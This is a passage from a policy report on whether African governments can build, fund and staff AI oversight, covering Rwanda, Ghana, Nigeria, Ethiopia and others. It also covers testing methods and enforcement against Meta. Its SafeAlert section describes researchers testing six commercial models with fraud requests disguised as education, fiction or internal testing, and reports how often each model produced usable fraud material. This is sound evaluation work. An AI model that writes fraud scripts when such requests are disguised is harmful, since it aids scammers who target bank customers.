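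Okolo, who is on Nigeria's list of contributors, proposes that governments make technology companies disclose their lobbying, their funding ties with officials and advisory bodies, and the full terms of their partnerships. She also wants dedicated public funding for AI regulators. The disclosure rules would cost very little. Nigeria has already published its contributors' names and employers, and it could add each company's written proposals and the ministry's replies. The AU could likewise publish the full terms of its memorandum with Google before the Commission drafts its model law.

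## What becomes of a strategy after it is adopted?

Governments that adopt an AI strategy usually promise a new office to carry it out. Many of these offices open years late, and some never open. The table compares what five governments promised with the latest known status of each promise.

| Government | Promised institution | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Responsible AI Office, within a year of the 2023 policy | Accounts conflict on whether it opened; the president named three executives of a new National AI Agency in October 2026 |
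| Ghana | Responsible AI Office (2023 strategy), then a Responsible AI Authority (2025–2035 strategy) | Still a plan in April 2026 |
| Indonesia | AI Ethics Council (2020 strategy) | Did not exist in April 2026 |
| Bangladesh | Seven regulatory bodies (2026 policy) | Still proposals in April 2026 |
| Ethiopia | AI institute | Operating, with 1.13 billion birr in the July 2025 budget |

The entries for Indonesia and Bangladesh rest on Chowdhury and Das, whose article contains errors. They write that Rwanda hosted ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2022, but it took place in Kigali in May 2023. They also cite the AGILE Index as showing a gap of more than 40 points between rich and middle-income countries in carrying out regulation, but middle-income countries score slightly higher on that index's effectiveness measure. They are more reliable on Bangladesh's civil service, where they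 worked for a decade.

### Rwanda's 1.6 percent

The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported in May 2023 that Rwanda's government expected its AI policy to cost $76.5 million over five years and that at least $1.2 million was "already funded or budgeted". That amount is about 1.6 percent of the total and would cover about a month of the policy's average spending.

That percentage reflects only the policy's early funding, because the newspaper published the figures within weeks of Cabinet's approval. In April 2025, the Gates Foundation promised $7.5 million over three years for an AI Scaling Hub in Rwanda, and by October the sum had grown to $17.5 million, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). The foundation's money equals 23 percent of the policy's estimated cost, but adding it to the $1.2 million would be a mistake because the policy's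 costing may not include the hub's projects.

Rwanda also pays for related work under other budget lines. The New Times' *How Rwanda's Digital Hub Project Could Boost Tech Startups* describes a $200 million digital programme that the World Bank co-finances. The programme costs more than twice as much as the AI policy, though much of it may be unrelated to AI.

The 1.6 percent figure therefore understates what Rwanda and its donors spend on AI, but the extra money adds little to oversight. The Scaling Hub's five flagship projects cover telemedicine, buying medicines, ultrasound, advice to farmers and marking pupils' work. The hub is also supposed to give regulatory guidance, but none of the five projects involves inspecting an AI system.

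It is harder to tell whether Rwanda has opened the office it promised than to trace its money. In the summary version of *The National AI Policy* (2023), the Ministry of ICT and Innovation recommended opening a Responsible AI Office within the ministry during the first year. It chose the office to lead three of the first six activities in its implementation plan, so any delay in opening it would hold up other work. In June 2024 a senior technologist at the ministry told The New Times that the ministry had already established an AI office. Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026 that the office had yet to open.

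Both accounts could be true if the ministry had a small team that never received the role described in the policy. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, made this more plausible in June 2026, when she told The New Times that several institutions worked on AI but none had "a single mandate" to drive it nationally. In the same article, *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, she explained why Cabinet had approved a new agency on 8 June.

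President Paul Kagame appointed the agency's heads of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships on 27 October (allAfrica, *National AI Agency Gets New Leaders*, 2026). The new head of operations previously ran the Scaling Hub, so the state has already recruited a manager from a project that began with donor money.

The agency's remit includes ethics and safety, but none of the five problems Ingabire said it should solve is oversight. She listed slow implementation, poor access to data, too little computing, a shortage of talent and a lack of investment. Moses Mugisha, who leads a Rwandan law students' association, argues in *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to AI Governance* (allAfrica, 2026) that the agency seems designed more for promotion than enforcement. Rwanda still has no binding AI law for the agency to enforce.

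Mugisha nonetheless defends Rwanda's approach of building skills before passing a law. He estimates that about 70 percent of the 2023 policy concerns skills, and reasons that a regulator who can't interpret a risk assessment can't apply a law that requires one. On this view, the lack of a law in 2023 was a deliberate choice. The argument is sound, but it justifies waiting only while the government is training people who will later work as regulators.

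### Ghana's two strategies

The text of Ghana's AI strategy changed during its long wait for Cabinet approval. The first strategy, launched in October 2023, covered 2023 to 2033 and already included a Responsible AI Office, according to AGORA's *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies. Ghana changed government in January 2025, and the new ministry's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, dated December 2025, covers 2025 to 2035. President John Mahama launched it on 24 April 2026.

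Ghana's revised timetable was out of date before the strategy's launch. The ministry had scheduled the first skills survey and a national training programme for 2025. It also wants the office, now called a Responsible AI Authority, to open in the strategy's first year. According to the Information Services Department's *Gov't Launches National AI Strategy 2025-2035*, the government was still announcing plans to establish the authority at the launch.

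The ministry suggests that the Data Protection Commission could host the Authority while the Authority builds up staff. Tech Labari's *Ghana's National AI Strategy Looks Great On Paper* calls this practical because the new body would not have to start from nothing. But the ministry also lists weak enforcement of data privacy rules among the country's problems, and it wants to turn the commission into an authority with regional offices and stronger enforcement. The commission would therefore have to host a new institution while going through its own expansion.

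The promised money has shrunk, or at least its intended use has changed. The ministry planned a National AI Fund of 5 billion cedis for the first five years, or about $300 million at Tech Labari's exchange rate. At the launch, Mahama announced $250 million for a computing centre and $20 million for carrying out the strategy (Nutsugah, 2026, *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy*). In October the communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, described the $20 million as seed money for the AI fund, according to Ghanamma's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026). That is about 7 percent of the planned fund, or less if the cedi is worth more than Tech Labari assumed.

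Ghanamma's *2027 Budget* (2026) reports $300 million over 2027 and 2028 for the AI centre and upgrading rural mobile networks from 2G to 4G, but gives no split between them. If the centre still costs $250 million, $50 million would be left for the rural networks. The centre will offer computing, laboratories, training and model testing, some of which a regulator could use. The report mentions no money for the Responsible AI Authority.

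In July the government also responded to doubts about implementation by promising a ten-year delivery framework with annual milestones, according to B&FT's *Nat'l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026). Annual milestones would help outsiders notice missed dates sooner, but the framework is another document, and the work it covers has hardly started.

### Indonesia, Bangladesh and Ethiopia

Indonesia's strategy runs to 2045, which puts little pressure on any one government to finish anything. Alongside the missing ethics council, Chowdhury and Das mention a major breach of the National Data Centre in 2024 and the introduction that year of facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework. An ethics council would hardly have prevented the breach, which was a security failure. It might have objected to the facial recognition, but an advisory council can't stop the police,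 so the lack of a law probably matters more.

Bangladesh has the opposite problem, because its policy creates too many institutions. If each of the seven proposed bodies started with a dozen seconded officials, the number that Chowdhury and Das expect at the planned data authority, the government would need about 84 people. The EU's AI Office has more staff than that and, as a single body, can move its specialists between tasks. Bangladesh would have to spread the few specialists it might find across seven bodies. The policy also includes a national large language model, which would require the same engineers.

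Seconded officials let a government open an office quickly, and they know how ministries work. But they usually expect to return to their own ministries, where their promotion is decided, so they have little reason to spend years learning to test AI systems or to challenge a ministry that uses a bad one. Chowdhury and Das recommend that Bangladesh start with one well-funded regulator and two or three sectors. That would let it give permanent posts to the few specialists it can hire.

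Ethiopia funds its AI institute directly from the federal budget. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025), citing the Ethiopian news outlet Shega, puts the July 2025 allocation at 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million), 42 percent more than the year before. The report, published by the firm Column Content, is useful for finding sources but needs checking, because two of its links on Egypt carry a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses.

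The institute's budget rose 42 percent in birr, which implies about 800 million birr the year before, but it probably fell in dollars. Ethiopia let the birr float in July 2024, and it lost more than half its value against the dollar within a year. This matters if the institute pays foreign suppliers for computing equipment.

Regular state funding is still an advantage over the other four countries, because the institute can hire without waiting for a donor. Onunwa and Shehu list its projects on breast cancer detection and software for Ethiopian languages, and courts are testing an AI system too. This looks like the work of a development laboratory. The budget figure does not show how much, if any, goes to the institute's duty to regulate private AI research.

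### Why offices stay unopened

A cost estimate in a strategy does not commit a finance ministry to pay. Onunwa and Shehu found that only a few African governments have dedicated multi-year AI budgets, and that most rely on donors or on general ICT money that officials can easily divert. They report that Kenya has 152 billion shillings, about $1.1 billion, to carry out its strategy by 2030, but do not say whether Parliament has approved any of it. Most of that sum is for infrastructure, which brings politicians more publicity than paying a regulator's staff every year.

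Even a funded office may fail to recruit. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), the entrepreneur Carl Mabuka writes that he wanted to hire someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. He could think of only two people in Kigali who could do it, and neither was free for the rest of the year. This is only one case, but a regulator that wanted to test a lender's model in Kinyarwanda would need people with similar skills and would usually pay less than a company.

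Ghana's ministry lists the emigration of AI specialists as a threat and remote jobs with foreign firms as an opportunity. Remote work keeps an engineer's income in Ghana, but the government then has to compete with foreign salaries even for people who never left. The ministry plans dedicated civil service grades for data protection and cybersecurity officers, which would give these specialists a career in government, though the ministry would still have to pay them enough to stay.

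Several ministries usually want a say in AI policy, and a new office takes work and money from some of them. Open rivalry is rarely documented, but overlapping mandates can be found in writing. Ghana's strategy provides for a Responsible AI Authority to coordinate the work and, in a separate chapter, a National AI Office to oversee policy and coordination between ministries. It includes no explanation of how the two would divide the job. Tech Labari doubts that the Authority could compel other ministries to cooperate, and notes that a lack of money and coordination has caused well-designed Ghanaian institutions to underperform before.

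A change of government can reopen decisions that seemed settled, as it did in Ghana, where the new administration kept the idea of a responsible AI office but rewrote the strategy around it. Political continuity doesn't guarantee speed. Rwanda took three years to get from its policy to its agency, even though Kagame and Ingabire were in office throughout.

Donors can fill the gap for a time, but they tend to fund projects with an end date, after which the government has to find the money if it wants to keep the staff. Ghana's ministry names the short life of donor-funded initiatives as a threat to its own strategy. Zambia is a clear example of the risk, since the Global Center on AI Governance lists the now-closed American aid agency USAID among the contributors to the country's 2024 strategy. That strategy set targets for the first 100 days, the first year and the second year, a timetable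 the center judged too short for problems such as unreliable electricity. The center also criticizes many African governments for building AI strategies on earlier digital plans they never completed.

### How late is the European Union?

Rich governments miss deadlines for AI institutions too. EU member states had to designate their enforcement bodies under the AI Act by August 2025. Chowdhury and Das count only eight of 27 that had done so, and Gao gave the same number for national contact points in March 2026, so at least 19 states missed the deadline. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies need to prove compliance also missed their deadline and now aim for late 2026.

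Delay alone does not prove weak state capacity, since most EU governments are late too. But late governments in the EU and Africa usually lack different things. Most EU states can give the new powers to a regulator that already has staff, a budget and experience of inspecting products. Their data protection authorities have enforced the same law since 2018. Rwanda and Ghana planned to create their offices from scratch, mainly to coordinate their strategies rather than to enforce rules.

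The consequences of being late also differ. The AI Act binds member states, and the European Commission can take a government that ignores it to the EU's Court of Justice. A Ghanaian minister who misses a date in a strategy may face difficult questions in Parliament, but no court can order the Authority to open.

A better test of capacity is whether anyone can act on a complaint in the meantime. A Ghanaian trader who is refused a loan because of a lender's AI model could complain to the Data Protection Commission today. The help she gets would depend on whether the commission has an investigator who can demand the lender's records, and hardly at all on whether a Responsible AI Authority exists to coordinate a strategy.

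## Can these governments test the AI systems they buy and depend on?

Testing an AI system before anyone relies on it could prevent some of the harm that investigators would otherwise examine afterwards, for example by demanding a lender's records. A small team can run a useful test for a few dollars, but it is much harder to obtain labelled local data and to keep access to the foreign models inside most products.

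### A test built for Nigeria

*Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) contains the most detailed African proposal for such testing. It covers Nigerian financial technology firms, 87.5 percent of which already use AI to detect fraud. Such a firm might ask a commercial language model whether a text message sent to a customer is a scam.

The three researchers built a test kit called SafeAlert. They divided Nigerian fraud into eight types, including fake job offers and SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal takes over the victim's phone number. They wrote 150 messages, modelled the genuine ones on real alerts from Nigerian banks, and labelled each message safe, suspicious or scam. An expert in Nigerian financial cybersecurity reviewed every label, and the team made 24 corrections. The review mattered most for genuine messages, because a normal Nigerian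 bank alert can look odd to an outsider. The team also wrote 160 requests for help committing fraud, some direct and others disguised as education, fiction or internal testing.

They tested six commercial models on all of this under three conditions: no instructions, a general instruction to be safe, and instructions that named Nigerian institutions and described local fraud. The table gives the share of fraud requests that produced usable fraud material.

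| Model | No instructions | General safety instruction | Nigerian instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 55% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 99% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 86% | 58% |

Instructions made five of the six models much safer but were less reliable in helping models recognise genuine messages. With no instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged 54 of the 66 genuine messages as suspicious or fraudulent. The general instruction cut this to 26, and the Nigerian instructions raised it again to 32. A bank that used the model with the Nigerian instructions would flag about half of its own alerts. Standard safety tests would not reveal this. The widely used HarmBench has a category for fraud, but it contains no Nigerian material and doesn't test whether a model can recognise a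 legitimate message.

The test is too small to rank the better models. Under the Nigerian instructions, Llama 3.3 wrongly flagged four genuine messages and Grok 3 Mini flagged six. With no instructions, Qwen missed all 58 scams but flagged 59 percent of the genuine messages, which is puzzling. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted a scam as missed if the model called it only "suspicious". If so, the miss rates overstate how many scams would reach customers without any warning.

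Running all six models cost less than $2.50, not counting labor. One person scored 2,880 responses to the fraud requests, which would take 48 hours at a minute each. The firm would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed models, and all six tested models are now old.

### Who would carry it out

Uduimoh and colleagues propose three tiers of testing, with firms running the tests and regulators requiring the results. In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered financial institutions to install automated systems against money laundering. The order requires annual audits after installation but no tests before purchase. The researchers want the bank to require a test report under the same order. The government's IT agency, NITDA, would write the technical guidelines, and Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission would ask for similar evidence from platforms that detect investment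 fraud.

| Tier | What it requires | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Checking that the system can tell genuine local messages from fraudulent ones | Lower-risk tools that deal with customers |
| Standard | The minimal test, plus fraud requests under several sets of instructions | None named |
| Enhanced | All three conditions from the study, with verification by an independent party | Fraud detection |

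One flaw in the tiers is that a customer chatbot in the minimal tier would not be tested with the fraud requests, although the researchers name customer chatbots as a place where a criminal could get a fraud script.

The scheme is still a proposal. The researchers set no pass mark, so a regulator would have to decide how many genuine alerts a bank may wrongly flag. They don't name an independent verifier. They wrote the test messages themselves, all in English, although Nigerian scammers also use Pidgin. They think the method could be adapted for Kenya and Ghana but have not tried it there.

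They conclude that Nigeria has the money and skills to meet a testing rule, but lacks a rule that specifies the tests. This is convincing for running the kit, which any competent developer could do. But building a kit for another sector takes someone who knows that sector well, and the central bank would need staff who can recognise a weak report.

The proposal also shows a problem with copying European law. The EU AI Act expressly excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category. A government that adopted the EU's list unchanged would not require testing of AI for fraud detection, which almost nine in ten Nigerian financial technology firms report using.

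### What a test of loan decisions needs

Testing for unfair lending takes far more data. The phone lender discussed earlier has a model that seems to refuse people who write in a regional language. Submitting the same application in two languages shows whether language changes the answer, but not how often the model refuses people who would have repaid, or whether that happens more often in one group.

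Suppose the model wrongly refuses 20 percent of creditworthy applicants who write in English and 25 percent of those who write in the regional language. Evaluators usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of cases they need in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

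The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The gap is squared, so detecting a gap half as wide takes roughly four times as many cases. With only 200 cases per group, the ministry would detect this gap about 22 percent of the time and would probably clear the lender.

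The calculation is quick, but each of the roughly 1,100 cases must be a person known to repay. If 95 percent of applicants repay, the ministry must follow about 1,160 borrowers in each group. If only 3 percent of applicants write in the regional language, the lender needs almost 39,000 applications to find that many. It must then lend to all 1,160 in each group, including those its model would refuse, and wait for the loans to fall due. The losses would be small, at most $2,900 per group if 58 borrowers default on $50 loans. The delay matters more, because the lender could keep using its model until the results arrive.

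Loan officers could instead judge past applications by hand. At fifteen minutes a file, 2,200 files would take one person about 14 weeks. But the officers would have to guess which applicants would have repaid, and they may share the model's bias.

### Should Africa have its own safety evaluations?

SafeAlert tests for everyday failures, while *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to disasters. It calls a risk severe if a frontier model could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 percent of its annual output. Leading AI developers set their economic threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6 percent of Britain's output but 150 percent of Kenya's. Under the 5 percent rule, the threshold would be about $6.5 billion in Kenya and $41 million in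 São Tomé and Príncipe, an amount that a single large cyberattack on a bank might reach.

Some argue that the same model can be more dangerous in one place than another because harm depends on local weaknesses as well as on the model. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary. A test that assumes a doctor will catch the model's mistakes could badly underestimate the danger in an understaffed clinic.

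Ireri and colleagues recommend system-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering, for places with weak state capacity. The evaluator lists every control that is supposed to prevent an accident and asks what would happen if each one failed. In a clinic, the evaluator might ask what the AI system does when the power goes out before a nurse can correct a dose, or when no nurse is on duty.

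Their evidence shows that African conditions differ from those in which developers design most tests, but it does not include a system that passed a foreign test and then failed in Africa. Other findings come closer to showing this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an international test of AI agents in July 2025, the automated judges, programs that score a model's answers, were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A foreign test can therefore score answers wrongly as well as contain the wrong questions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, a UN scientific panel found that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, an error that safety tests of frontier models rarely check for in the languages concerned.

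One objection is that African evaluators would duplicate work done elsewhere, and Ireri and colleagues concede part of this. They conclude that misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow what people intend, is caused by training methods that are the same everywhere. African conditions may expose such failures but don't create a separate kind. Whether a model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen doesn't depend on the country either. Repeating such tests in every country would waste the time of scarce specialists.

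Testing how a model behaves in Hausa, or in a clinic without a doctor, does not duplicate existing work, but it can build on it. Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, lets researchers change the language and setting of a test and keep the rest. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, found that existing lists of harms were not written mainly with Africa in mind, and combined them with advice from two experts on African AI governance to produce its own ten categories.

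Cost is a more serious objection to testing frontier models. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a project needing 50 million tokens (the word fragments companies charge for) could cost $6,000 a month, at $10 per million. But 50 million tokens at that price cost $500, so their total must assume much heavier use or cover a whole year. The equipment to run the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even second-hand, while a mid-sized model needs a machine worth $4,500 to $9,000. An evaluator can save money by using a small model for simple cases and paying for a frontier model only for difficult ones.

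Local data also takes time to collect, so a government may deploy a system before a careful test is finished. Ireri and colleagues suggest starting with failures that could cause the worst harm. Their definition covers only sudden harm that would not have happened without AI, so it excludes a lender that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of traders over ten years. A ministry with two specialists should probably start with ordinary tests like SafeAlert.

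### What dependence hides from a buyer

A chatbot that a ministry buys from a local firm often relies on foreign products. The local firm writes the instructions, a company abroad supplies the model, and another may supply the cloud servers. CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?* points out that a public service can come to depend on all of these, and that somebody has to be responsible for evaluating the risks.

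The ministry can usually send questions to the model and read its answers, which evaluators call black-box access, but it can't inspect the model's internal workings or training data. It may not know which model its supplier uses, and if the model's owner replaces that version, the ministry's old test results no longer describe what citizens are using. Providers charge in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can make both the service and the tests more expensive.

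Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that all relied on temporary resources, such as grants or free credits from the companies that sell the models. None reported access to a commercial model's internals or to a pre-release version. Researchers who need a company's credits also have a reason to avoid findings that might offend it.

Only two projects were highly independent, meaning that the evaluators could choose what to test, run the tests and publish the results without anyone else's approval. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, tested speech recognition with grant money and about 20 hours of processor time. A South African team tested software for detecting sentiment in text, using its university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Projects in which African researchers designed the tests but did not control the computing were only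 partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern results partly from their definition, which counts the ability to run tests as part of independence.

The obstacle to testing is sometimes a lack of staff rather than computing power. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a study of AI that reads ultrasound images of fetuses, and a team in Barcelona designed and ran the evaluation. The evaluation needed only one consumer graphics card, but the hospitals lacked staff with the skills and the authority to do the analysis. Similarly, in the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing that other countries' institutes ran.

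African governments give this dependence little attention in their strategies and public statements, as Iluobe and Selvan found.

### Are national models a remedy?

Egypt and Nigeria have responded by releasing their own language models, both built on foreign ones. The Applied Innovation Center of Egypt's communications ministry built Karnak on Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the center's *Karnak*. The center enlarged the model, improved its handling of Arabic text and trained it further. Awarri Technologies, a company working with the Nigerian government, built Atlas on Llama-3 8B, from the American company Meta.

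Egypt and Nigeria therefore still depend on foreign technology, but in a different way. Alibaba and Meta published these models for anyone to download, so neither company can switch off or secretly change the two countries' copies. Evaluators can test the exact version in use as often as they like. They still can't see all the data used to train the original models, and any bias or hidden weakness in those models may carry over.

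Egypt launched Karnak, its national AI language model, on 11 February 2026. ITIDA, the government's IT industry agency, calls it the highest-ranking Arabic model in two size classes in *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), but does not say who compiled the ranking. The government announced a school tutor and a legal assistant that run on Karnak, and the OECD reports that officials also use the model to process documents. Because the model is public, Egyptian universities could test how well it does each of these jobs.

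Outsiders have already tested Atlas. Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the model's official description, relies on scores from human judges, who gave it 4.21 out of 5 in English and 2.69 in Yoruba. In Hausa they gave it 1.11 for fairness and a perfect 5.00 for usefulness, which makes the ratings hard to trust. About six weeks after the release, *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025) compared Atlas with Llama-3 on seven kinds of task, including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension. Its scores are averages out of 100.

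| Language | Llama-3 8B | Atlas | Atlas, given worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 |

Atlas does better than Llama-3 in all four languages, but it is still much weaker in the Nigerian languages than in English. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without being shown examples, Atlas got 39 percent right in Yoruba, compared with 33 percent for guessing. A ministry could not rely on it to explain a benefits decision to a Yoruba speaker.

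The licence also limits the model to 1,000 active users a month without a separate commercial agreement, and Awarri Technologies and the communications ministry accept no liability for damage. The ministry leads both the promotion and the oversight of the model, so it would have to publish any bad news about its own product.

The most durable benefit may be the data. TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025) describes how thousands of Nigerians recorded their voices in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and other languages for the project. Similar recordings, kept out of training, could be used to test any company's speech system. But much of the text that trained Atlas was translated by Google and OpenAI software, and would be poor test material because it may contain those systems' errors.

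In July 2026, Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched a programme with the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, to build models on Nigeria's template (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). The OECD considers it unworkable for most countries to rely only on building models or only on buying them, and recommends combining local data with smaller models for particular purposes.

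### Making test results a condition of purchase

A government buying an AI system can demand test results without passing a law. Its tender for a chatbot could require error rates in each main language, the name and version of the underlying model, and notice before the supplier changes it. The contract could also require the supplier to keep logs and let the ministry run its own tests. The ministry should keep some of its test cases secret so bidders can't train their systems on the answers. It can turn down a bidder that refuses these terms, which is much simpler than prosecuting a company abroad.

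Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal government rule, requires federal departments to test automated systems for bias before they go live. When departments use proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it. Canada introduced the directive without an AI act, so a finance ministry or procurement agency elsewhere could issue a similar rule.

No example has come to light of an African government testing the AI systems it buys. The African Union's continental strategy recommends that governments review their standards for buying AI, but doesn't specify any tests to include. Uduimoh and colleagues found no Nigerian or continental instrument that specifies what tests a system must pass before a government buys it. They want the AU to add such requirements to its guidelines for the strategy's first phase, which ends this month.

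Nigeria's central bank has given banks until September 2027 to comply with its order on money laundering, and other institutions until March 2028. A testing requirement issued in the next few months could still influence many of their purchases. These are private purchases, so the requirement would depend on the central bank's authority over the institutions it regulates.

Public procurement has a similar limit, because it covers only what the state buys and would not reach the phone lender. It can also miss systems the state gets for free. Google has offered free AI products to African officials, and donors are paying for AI in clinics. A ministry that accepts a free system may never issue a tender, so it would have to write the same testing conditions into its agreement with the donor.

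## Can regulators enforce rules against foreign technology companies?

Where procurement terms don't apply, regulators and courts have to act. Their record against foreign technology companies comes mostly from disputes over personal data. Kenya made one company delete the iris scans it had collected. Nigeria imposed far larger penalties on Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but its regulators have since given up or lost some of them.

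### Who enforces today

Data protection, competition, consumer, telecoms and advertising authorities already regulate parts of what technology companies do. In Nigeria, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission and the Advertising Regulatory Council had all penalised Meta by the spring of 2025. The penalties totalled $290m, according to *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for 'violations'*, a statement by the Media Foundation for West Africa. Nigerians have also sued Meta, and courts decided two of their cases in September 2026.

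| Who acted against Meta | Sum imposed or claimed | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| FCCPC | $220 million | Tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025; settlement talks in September 2026 |
| Data protection authority | $32.8 million | Authority set aside its own orders in a settlement, October 2025 |
| Advertising council | ₦60 billion (about $37 million) | Court struck it down in June 2026 |
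| A non-profit and five individuals in Lagos | $200 million | Court awarded $100,000 |
| One woman in Delta State | $25 million | Court dismissed the case |

Some of these results depended on the regulator's legal authority. According to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026), the Federal High Court found that the advertising council had exceeded its powers and denied Facebook's Nigerian company a fair hearing. Meta raised similar objections against the FCCPC and lost. The tribunal held that the commission may protect competition and consumers even in industries with their own regulator, according to an FCCPC statement (2025).

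The FCCPC won another dispute over its powers in July 2026. An association of mobile service companies had challenged its digital lending regulations, and a restraining order blocked their enforcement until the court ruled, according to allAfrica's *Court Upholds FCCPC's Powers to Regulate Over N400bn Consumer Airtime Lending Market* (2026). If the phone lender in the earlier example operated in Nigeria, a trader it refused a loan could now complain to the FCCPC as well as to the data protection authority, and neither would need an AI law to open a case.

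Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, invited about 400 Nigerian lawyers in a WhatsApp group to answer questions about AI in early 2024. The 27 who replied, and seven others in a later focus group, worried about data privacy and the lack of enforceable rules, and doubted that Nigerian institutions were ready. So few volunteers can't represent the profession, and most of them answered before the FCCPC announced its penalty against Meta. The courts have since given them some reason to think better of the FCCPC, though less of the other two regulators.

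### The $220 million penalty

The FCCPC began investigating WhatsApp and Meta in 2020 and worked with the data protection authority for 38 months. Its final order, on 19 July 2024, imposed the $220 million penalty for exploiting and discriminating against Nigerian consumers. ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million for violating data protection and consumer rights* reports that the violations included sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation. The commission relied on competition and consumer law, which allowed it to treat a privacy breach as an abuse of market power.

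The order also required Meta to change how it treats users. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, thought this more important than the financial penalty, which a company of Meta's size might regard as a "cost of doing business". One requirement was a screen where users could agree or refuse to let WhatsApp share extra data with third parties, and both regulators had to approve its design in advance.

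Meta appealed, arguing that it had not received a fair hearing, that the demands were vague, and that the deadlines were technically impossible (Onyekachi, 2025, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*). On 25 April 2025 the tribunal rejected almost all of these objections. It removed one of the commission's orders for lack of legal basis, kept the full penalty, and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. That is very little for 38 months of work, so the commission had to cover nearly all of the cost from its own budget.

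The tribunal ordered Meta to return to its 2016 data-sharing policy, stop passing Nigerian users' information to Facebook and others, confirm its compliance by 1 July 2025, and pay its fine within 60 days of 30 April, according to 21st Century Chronicle. Meta warned in response that it might reconsider its operations in Nigeria. Two months after the payment deadline, its services were still running and neither side would say whether it had paid, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine*.

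Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the FCCPC. Nigeria had probably not collected the full fine more than two years after imposing it, since Meta would have had little left to negotiate if it had already paid in full.

### How the data protection authority gave up its orders

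Nigeria's data protection authority opened its own investigation of Meta in September 2023, under the new Data Protection Act. After 17 months it found that Meta had profiled Nigerians for advertising without their specific consent and had sent their data abroad without approval. The violations affected more than 60 million people. In February 2025 the authority ordered Meta to change its practices and pay the equivalent of $32.8 million.

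Meta went to court in March, and the judge refused to suspend the orders while the case continued. In October, on the day the court was due to rule, the two sides said they had agreed to settle. The newspaper Premium Times later obtained certified copies of the agreement and compared it with the original orders in a report that allAfrica republished as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026).

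| Subject | Orders of February 2025 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising based on profiles | Seek express and specific consent immediately | Use an appropriate lawful basis |
| Sending data abroad | Stop unless the authority approves | Have safeguards |
| Effects of algorithms | Assess their impact on human rights and democracy | Take account of the Act's general rules on impact assessments |
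| Data on people who don't use Meta's services | Stop collecting it from users | No specific promise |
| Money | $32.8 million | Meta pays the authority's lawyers |

The Act already required most of what Meta promised. Meta only has to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards, and the authority can't reopen the settled matters, although it may act on new breaches.

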